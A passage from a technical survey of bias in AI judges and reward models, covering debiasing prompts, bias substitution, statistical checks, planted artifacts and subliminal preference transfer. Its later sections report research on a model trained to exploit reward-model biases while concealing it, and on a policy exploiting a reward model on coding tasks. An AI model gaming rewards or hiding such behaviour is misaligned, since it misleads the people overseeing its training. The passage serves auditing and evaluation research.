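This avoids counting a judge as biased when it could not identify the better answer in the first place. Among 18 judges, the rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus 7B, a model built for judging.

The rate also counts changes that have nothing to do with the feature. A judge that is unsure about a pair may change its verdict after any rewording. The paper reports how often judges switched in each direction, which is more informative:

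| Judge | Original accuracy | BSR | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% | 384 | 291 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama) | 83.0% | 11.4% | 288 | 243 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reward model | 83.1% | 23.3% | 588 | 161 |

The last two judges were equally accurate on the original pairs. Adding the features lowered overall accuracy by 14 points for the Llama reward model but by only 1.5 for the Skywork model, a drop that could be due to chance. Most of the Skywork model's 11.4% is therefore probably not bias in favour of the added features. The totals combine several biases, though, so a judge that overvalues one feature and undervalues another could have a small overall drop.

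An ordinary judge built on Llama 3.1 8B was 79.8% accurate on the original pairs and 60.0% accurate on the altered ones. The paper's debiased version, trained on answers that combined an attractive feature with an error, was more accurate on the altered pairs (83.7%) than on the originals (77.2%). It may have learned to treat formatting or confident language as a sign of a bad answer. This mistake raises a judge's score when only the worse answer has the feature, so researchers also need pairs in which the better answer has it.

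Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested whether judges can avoid bias without further training. They added invented citations to wrong answers and left the correct ones plain, then compared an ordinary prompt with two remedies. One was a warning about the bias, and the other had the judge criticize its first verdict and decide again. These are the shares of correct verdicts:

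| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Claude initially got 106 of the 500 pairs wrong. The warning corrected 62 of these errors, and self-criticism corrected only 28. When self-criticism failed, the judge had typically correctly identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still classified its verdict as unbiased. On wrong answers with professional formatting, the warning slightly lowered accuracy for all three judges, while self-criticism raised it.

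Another of their tests pairs wrong answers that sound certain with correct ones that contain phrases such as "It is possible that". An error on such a pair could come from a bias toward confident answers or from a reasonable dislike of needless hedging, so the test doesn't isolate the bias.

### When a debiased judge calls too many ties

A warning can also make a judge worse at recognizing real differences. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) studied this with citations in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*. When they added citations to an answer without changing its content, the correct verdict was a tie, but GPT-5.5 preferred the version with citations 85.8% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash did so about half the time.

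They then wrote five prompts. The first doesn't mention citations, the second gives a mild warning about them, and the rest are increasingly strict. They tested these on 100 pairs that people considered nearly equal, where the answer with citations was slightly less specific. With the first prompt, GPT-5.5 chose that answer 50.5% of the time, Claude 10.0% and DeepSeek 24.5%. With the mild warning, all three rates fell to zero.

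Another 100 pairs had a real difference in quality. Both answers reached the correct conclusion, but the one with citations left out a step in the supporting evidence. Two annotators independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of these pairs. The judges chose it at these rates:

| Judge | No mention of citations | Mild warning | Correctness first | Tie required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 2% |
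| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 71.5% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 96.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 99.5% | 43% | 52% |

Nearly all the other verdicts were ties, so the strictest prompts removed the preference for citations but also hid real differences in quality. The drop in the last column is unsurprising, because that prompt tells judges to call a tie when two correct answers differ only in supporting detail. The result for the "correctness first" prompt is more worrying, because three of the four judges often called a tie even though that prompt allows them to decide between correct answers by how complete the evidence is. The mild warning caused little loss, so the stricter wording was probably unnecessary here.

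When one answer was plainly wrong, the commercial judges still chose the right one at least 93% of the time, so checking them on obvious errors would not have revealed the problem.

This matters when a team wants to show that debiasing did not harm a policy's answers. Suppose the old policy's answers are better on 60% of prompts and the new policy's on 40%, always by a moderate amount. A judge that detects every difference gives the new policy a 40% win rate. If the judge detects only 11% of the differences and scores the rest as ties, each counted as half a win, the new policy gets 48.9%, and the team may conclude that debiasing did no harm. If the ties fall at random, the team would need about nine times as many prompts to detect the decline.

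Zhao, Wang and Chen recovered most of the lost verdicts with a two-step method. A model first reduces each answer to its claims, evidence and reasoning, leaving out the citations, and then compares the two summaries. With this method, judges chose the complete answer in at least 96.5% of the pairs, but it cost more than five times as much as a single judgment. The model also records what evidence is missing in the first step, so it may already be doing much of the judging there.

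A test set should therefore include pairs for which a tie is correct and pairs in which one answer is better. A judge that always called ties would pass on the first kind but fail on the second. *Judging the Judges* uses both kinds to test for length bias. In some pairs, one answer is padded to be about 2.8 times longer than the other without being better, and in others the shorter answer is an incomplete copy of the longer one. Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemini models favoured the padded answers, GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones. All five chose the complete answer over the incomplete copy at least 88% of the time.

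### When a rewrite changes more than one feature

These tests depend on how well the pairs isolate the feature, and a language model wrote most of the pairs. RATE cancels the changes that a model makes in both directions, but changing some features also changes others. In the excerpts that Bharadwaj and colleagues print from one vagueness pair, the specific answer is plain prose, while the vague one has eight labelled headings and a summary. A judge may therefore prefer the vague answer for its headings. RATE's second rewrite can't fix this if the model adds headings whenever it makes an answer vaguer and leaves them out when it makes one more specific.

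Length is difficult to test on its own because the extra words have to say something. The researchers told GPT-4o to make the answer longer but "change *nothing* else", which is impossible. If it adds a useful example, the judge may be right to prefer the longer version. Comparing the judge's verdicts with human verdicts helps, because people saw the same extra words.

The instructions can also contain mistakes. In the study's published prompts, the one for removing list formatting is identical to the one for removing flattery. This is probably a copying error in the paper, but if GPT-4o really received that prompt, the list results did not measure the effect of list formatting.

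In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, two annotators checked 100 pairs altered by Gemini and 100 training pairs altered by GPT-4o. The target feature was present in 95% of the Gemini pairs and 87% of the GPT-4o pairs, and the better answer was still better in 97% and 96%, respectively. However, the researchers had already removed many unsuitable pairs. In one of the removed pairs, the user wrote "I want to argue with you", and the rewrite turned the worse answer into a well-organized guide to debating that was more useful than the supposedly better answer.

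An AI judge does the filtering, which brings back the original problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro discarded every rewritten pair in the benchmark where its verdict differed from the human label, and only 291 of the 500 length pairs remained. Some of the discarded pairs were surely bad. In others, the extra length may have swayed Gemini's verdict, and these would have been the best tests of other judges with the same weakness. The benchmark may therefore understate biases that other judges share with Gemini.

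A short program can make some edits without a language model, such as removing bold text or adding a fixed compliment to the start of an answer. Zhao, Wang and Chen added their citations by template, but this also made the answers longer, so they made further versions to separate the effects of citations and length. GPT-5.5 and Claude chose the original answer over one padded with extra words but no citations more than 99% of the time, so length could not explain their preference for citations.

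When changing a feature requires a language model to rewrite the answer, researchers can count words, headings and technical terms in both versions and discard pairs that differ in more than the target feature. They can repeat the test with a rewriting model from another developer. They can also include a feature that should make no difference, such as whether the answer starts with a vowel, to see how large an effect the test shows when there is none. These checks cover only features that someone has thought to test.

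It also helps to build the pairs from the policy's own answers, because its lists may look different from GPT-4o's, and a judge that ignores GPT-4o's lists may still reward the policy's.

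## Finding biases that moved or were never named

A team can use paired answers to show that its judge no longer overvalues lists, and count lists to show that its policy writes fewer of them. But the policy may have picked up a different feature that the judge rewards, or kept one that nobody thought to count. Researchers ran into a similar problem with word vectors before AI judges were common.

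### A correction that passed its own test

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words with similar uses have similar vectors. Vectors learned from ordinary text reflect stereotypes in that text. For example, the vector for "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he". Researchers measured this gender bias by how far a word lies along the direction between "he" and "she".

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two corrections that had greatly reduced this measure. Hard-Debiased removes the part of each neutral word's vector that lies along the he–she direction. GN-GloVe trains new vectors that concentrate gender in one number, which users can then drop.

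Gonen and Goldberg looked for remaining traces of bias in the words that were originally most biased. They had an algorithm split 1,000 of these words into two groups by similarity alone, then checked whether the groups matched the words' original male or female leaning. They trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict that leaning and tested it on 4,000 others. Guessing would give 50% on either test. They also checked whether a word's original bias still predicted how many of its nearest neighbors had leaned male or female.

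| Test | Hard-Debiased: before | Hard-Debiased: after | GN-GloVe: before | GN-GloVe: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping by similarity | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation with neighbors' bias | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The corrections moved words relative to "he" and "she" but left most other distances nearly unchanged. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

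A team can make the same mistake if it corrects a policy using one measure of bias and then evaluates it with that measure. The parallel is loose, though, because Gonen and Goldberg found an old bias that had remained, whereas a policy trained against a corrected reward can also develop a new one. Finding a trace of a bias also doesn't prove that the trace does harm. "Nurse" and "caregiver" have similar embeddings partly because the jobs are similar, and a good correction should preserve that similarity. Likewise, a policy trained on a judge's labels should still show some of their effects, because the judge also taught it something useful.

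### A length penalty that cost accuracy

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction that changed more than its target. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes several answers to each prompt and training favors those that score above the group's average. Each answer's score came from a Skywork reward model, minus a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. The researchers trained four policies at each penalty.

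| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the policy stated in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a team that checked only length and MMLU would have reported a success. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty redirected the policy toward sounding confident, because hedging takes up tokens and reward models tend to score a lack of hedging as confidence.

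The experiment clearly shows that the penalty did damage elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence that the reward model's bias toward confidence was the cause. Stated confidence rose only slightly, and a penalty on tokens would discourage hedging even if the reward model scored hedged and confident answers equally. Shorter answers may also have left less room for reasoning. Testing the reward model on confident and cautious versions of the same answer would help separate these explanations.

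It is also hard to predict where a bias will move. In a separate analysis of 14,375 answers to people who had described a dispute in which they were at fault, Lamparth and colleagues found that answers taking the person's side were about 125 characters shorter. This suggests that a length penalty might encourage sycophancy, meaning agreement with users at the expense of the truth. But sycophancy didn't change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

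Even the bias that a correction targets can appear smaller than it is. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published length correction to five reward models. Across all AlpacaEval answers, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four strongest reward models now favored shorter answers, three of them more strongly than they had favored longer ones before the correction.

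### Tracking many features at once

The simplest search uses a feature panel, a list of features that the team measures in the policy's answers before and after the correction. The team should write the list before seeing the corrected policy's answers, so that the team can't leave out features that make the correction look bad.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing for at least length, confidence and sycophancy biases. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that five high-quality reward models still had problems with all three, and also favored the styles of particular models. The test should also cover features that seem unrelated to the correction. When Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to exploit a reward model on programming tasks, the policy's sycophancy rose by 22.5%, although nothing had rewarded sycophancy (*Adversarial Reward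 Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*).

Bharadwaj and colleagues used something like a small panel when they corrected length, jargon and vagueness together. The reward models moved toward human preferences on all three. Their preference for longer answers, for example, moved a little more than halfway to the human rate. This suggests the three corrections didn't undo one another, but a bias that had moved would more likely appear in a feature that nobody had corrected.

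After choosing the features, the team should have the old and corrected policies answer the same new prompts, along with a policy trained on unbiased labels if it has one. The policies need to write their own answers because, as Lamparth and colleagues prove, no score computed only on a fixed set of existing answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias, even if the score includes each answer's true quality. The same corrected reward model can improve one starting policy and harm another, and the fixed answers would look identical in both cases. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none with enough evidence to rule out that the bias had moved.

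The team then needs to allow for the number of tests. With 40 features and no real changes, it should expect two differences to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported changes that are false. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

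$$p_{(i)} \leq \frac{i}{m}\,\alpha$$

where $i$ is its position in the list and $\alpha$ is the chosen rate. That feature and all those before it count as changed. Suppose the five smallest of 40 p-values are 0.0004, 0.002, 0.003, 0.011 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. At a 5% rate, the first five thresholds are 0.00125, 0.0025, 0.00375, 0.005 and 0.00625, so the team reports three changes instead of five.

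A reported change counts as a shifted artifact only if the judge also rewards the feature more than it deserves, which the team can test with counterfactual pairs. If the policy trained on unbiased labels shows the same increase in the feature, the new answers may simply be better.

If the panel finds no change, the value of that result depends on how small a change it could have detected. Suppose the panel tests 40 features and only one changes. If about 30% of answers contain that feature, each policy answers 500 prompts, and the errors are independent, the feature's rate must move by about 12 points for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 4,000 prompts, a change of about 4 points is enough. Correcting for multiple tests reduces false alarms but makes real shifts harder to detect, so the team should report the range of changes it cannot rule out for each feature. Even a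 very large panel supports only what Lamparth and colleagues call "no substitution within the measured panel".

### Training a classifier to find the difference

A classifier can pick up differences that nobody has listed, as BERT did with the students in the preference leakage experiments. The team trains it to tell the corrected policy's answers from those of a control policy that never learned from the judge:

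1. Train the control from the same starting model, on the same prompts and for as long, using labels from people or an unrelated judge.
2. Have both policies answer a new set of prompts.
3. Train the classifier on the answers to half the prompts, and test it on the other half so that it can't succeed by memorizing topics.
4. Repeat the test with two control policies from separate training runs.
5. Find out which features the classifier uses, and test whether the judge rewards them.

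The fourth step matters because any two trained models may write differently. These invented results show how to use the comparison:

| Policies the classifier has to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected policy and control | 91% |
| Corrected policy and control | 74% |
| Two controls from separate runs | 62% |

Chance differences between training runs seem to account for accuracy of about 62%, so the team has to explain the rise to 74%. It can read the answers that the classifier identifies most confidently, then remove a suspected feature from all the answers and retrain the classifier. If removing lists lowers accuracy to 64%, lists probably explain most of the difference. But the control's labels have their own peculiarities, and the classifier may have found one of those. A second control trained on labels from another source would help check this.

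A classifier is poor at finding small changes in a single feature. If the feature appears in a share $p_1$ of the corrected policy's answers and a smaller share $p_2$ of the control's, a classifier that uses nothing else can reach an accuracy of only

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2}$$

when it sees equal numbers of answers from each. If 41% of the corrected policy's answers contain lists and 38% of the control's do, that is 51.5%. The team would need about 8,700 test answers for an 80% chance of distinguishing this from guessing. A classifier is more useful when many small differences occur together, because it can combine them.

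By the same formula, if the best possible classifier were right only 52% of the time, no feature, named or not, could differ in frequency by more than 4 points. A real classifier may miss differences that a better one would find, so a null result shows only that this classifier found nothing with this much data. The team can test its sensitivity by adding a known feature to some answers and checking whether the classifier detects it.

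Beigi and colleagues use a related classifier during training. It learns to tell good answers from exploitative ones using a reward model's internal state, while another policy searches for exploits that the classifier misses. Training then lowers the reward for answers that the classifier rates as likely exploits. With Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary reinforcement learning increased the average answer length from 142 tokens to 341, while their method kept it to 157.

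One way to find exploits is to look for answers that earn a very high reward but differ from the rejected answer in ways that the answers people preferred usually don't. This could miss an artifact inherited from the labels. If the preferred answers are usually longer, for example, extra length looks like a normal improvement.

### Planting an artifact and trying to find it

Neither a panel nor a classifier shows how often it misses a real bias. A team can estimate this by planting a known bias. It might choose a harmless habit that the starting policy rarely shows, such as ending an answer with a proverb, and change some labels so that answers ending this way win more often. It then trains one policy on the changed labels and another on the original ones, and confirms that the first has learned the habit.

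The team then applies its debiasing method and measures the proverbs again. To test for substitutes, it can make the labels favor rhetorical questions too, but correct only the bias toward proverbs. People who don't know what the team planted should run the panel and the classifier. They should also examine some policies without a planted artifact, so the team can see how often they raise false alarms.

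The last step is to train the corrected policy further and see whether the artifact returns. If the new labels come from the biased judge, almost any policy may learn the artifact, so the team should give the same training to a policy that never had it. Suppose proverbs rise from 3% to 20% of answers in the corrected policy, but only from 3% to 8% in the comparison policy. The larger rise in the corrected policy suggests that the correction had suppressed the habit without fully removing it. The evidence is stronger if proverbs also return during training on unrelated data.

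The best-known planted biases come from an auditing game that Marks and colleagues described in 2025. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that four human teams investigated a model trained to exploit biases in reward models while concealing that it did so. *Diff Mining* (2026) explains that the model had learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly. These included the beliefs that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate is inappropriate, and that they penalize a certain feature in Kotlin code.

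A feature panel can miss biases that few people would think to include. *Diff Mining* doesn't need a panel. It compares the scores that models give to possible next tokens to find words that fine-tuning made more likely. These words included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", and "AI" appeared several times, which pointed to the common theme. Someone still has to work out a rule from such clues, and a preference for a certain sentence rhythm might not produce a revealing word.

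The auditing game differs from inherited bias because the researchers taught the model its beliefs directly and trained it to hide them. A normal policy learns artifacts from labels and isn't trained to hide them. The keyword experiment by Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee is closer to inherited bias, because the policy learned to mention "AI" from preference labels.

Planting artifacts lets a team estimate how strongly a null result counts against a shifted bias. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that its correction shifted the bias, and its search raises a false alarm on 10% of clean policies. If the search finds 80% of planted artifacts, finding nothing lowers the chance of a shift to 18%. If it finds only 30% of them, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 44%. The detection rate is also uncertain, because a search that found all ten planted artifacts could still miss as many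 as 26% of similar ones. Real artifacts may also be subtler than planted ones, which would make these estimates too optimistic.

### Preferences that pass through meaningless text

A judge's preference can reach a policy even when the training text never mentions it. Researchers call this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the original setup, in which a model instructed to love cats writes sequences of numbers. Researchers filter out any reference to cats and train a second model, the student, on the numbers. They then ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" to see whether it has acquired the preference.

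*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels alone could have this effect. A neutral student, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy of the model, instructed to love a particular animal, acted as the judge. The researchers measured how much this instruction raised the probability of each sequence, then labeled the sequence with the largest increase the winner and the one with the smallest the loser. They used DPO to train one student on these labels and another on the same labels reversed.

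The student with normal labels usually gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the other student did across 50 versions of a question about the student's favorite animal. This happened on 96% of the versions for lions and 82% for cats, but only 52% for pandas. The versions were very similar, so these percentages are less certain than they would be with 50 independent questions.

The labels were also unusually well suited to passing on the preference, because the researchers had subtracted the judge's ordinary rating of each sequence. In a preliminary test, the judge instead chose between two sequences by giving a verdict, as AI judges usually do, and the students moved in the wrong direction for all three animals. Using a judge that had already learned to prefer the animal, rather than one that was only instructed to, gave better results for lions and pandas but not for cats. A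 second round of labelling and training strengthened the overall effect when students imitated the winning sequences, but weakened it under DPO.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, October 2026) extended this work to GRPO. The students had between 1 and 2 billion parameters and wrote only lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was usually the student's own base model, instructed or fine-tuned to prefer one animal. It scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text, and the student learned only from its own lists and those scores.

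Each run had a partner that started from the same weights but had a judge with a different favorite animal. Let $B$ be how much more probable a student finds "elephant" than "tiger" as its favorite, measured in log-probability and averaged over 40 questions. The transfer is half the difference between the changes in $B$ in the two runs:

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left(\Delta B_{\text{elephant judge}} - \Delta B_{\text{tiger judge}}\right)$$

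This cancels changes that would have happened with either judge. The experiment had 48 cells, combining two students, two kinds of judge, two kinds of text and six pairs of animals. Kim and Choi excluded two cells because the students wrote too few valid lists. They found transfer in 17 of the others at a 5% false discovery rate, always toward the judge's animal. One more narrowly missed that threshold but met their looser 10% one. Under a stricter method that allows for any dependence between cells, 10 remained.

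The effects were small. In the 18 cells, the relative probability of the two animals differed between paired runs by about 2% to 18%. Kim and Choi tested sampled answers in 12 cells and found shifts in two, neither of which held up after they corrected for multiple tests. They also tried judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, they had established transfer in 6 of 12 cells, but in two of these the student moved away from the judge's preference. The student's implied choices shifted by at most one percentage point.

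The text still contained some clues. Judges favored invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, or numbers of a certain size. A classifier might have found these patterns, but a panel would have missed them unless someone had thought to include number size. In two cells, Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward on which the paired judges differed, and the transfer disappeared. This is good evidence that the judges' preferences caused the transfer in those cells.

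Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any cell when the judge came from the other model family. They also detected none in the cells they tested with larger judges of 8 billion parameters, including those from the student's own family. These comparisons used eight pairs of runs per cell, while each of the 18 positive results used at least 16, so small effects could have gone unnoticed. But across all cells combined, transfer was clearly weaker with the other family's judges than with the student's own model as judge.

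These results suggest that hidden preferences are a greater concern when the judge and the policy share a base model. A small judge from another family may be less likely to pass on a preference for elephants through random numbers. It can still teach the policy to write long answers or too many lists, because those features are visible in the answers it labels.
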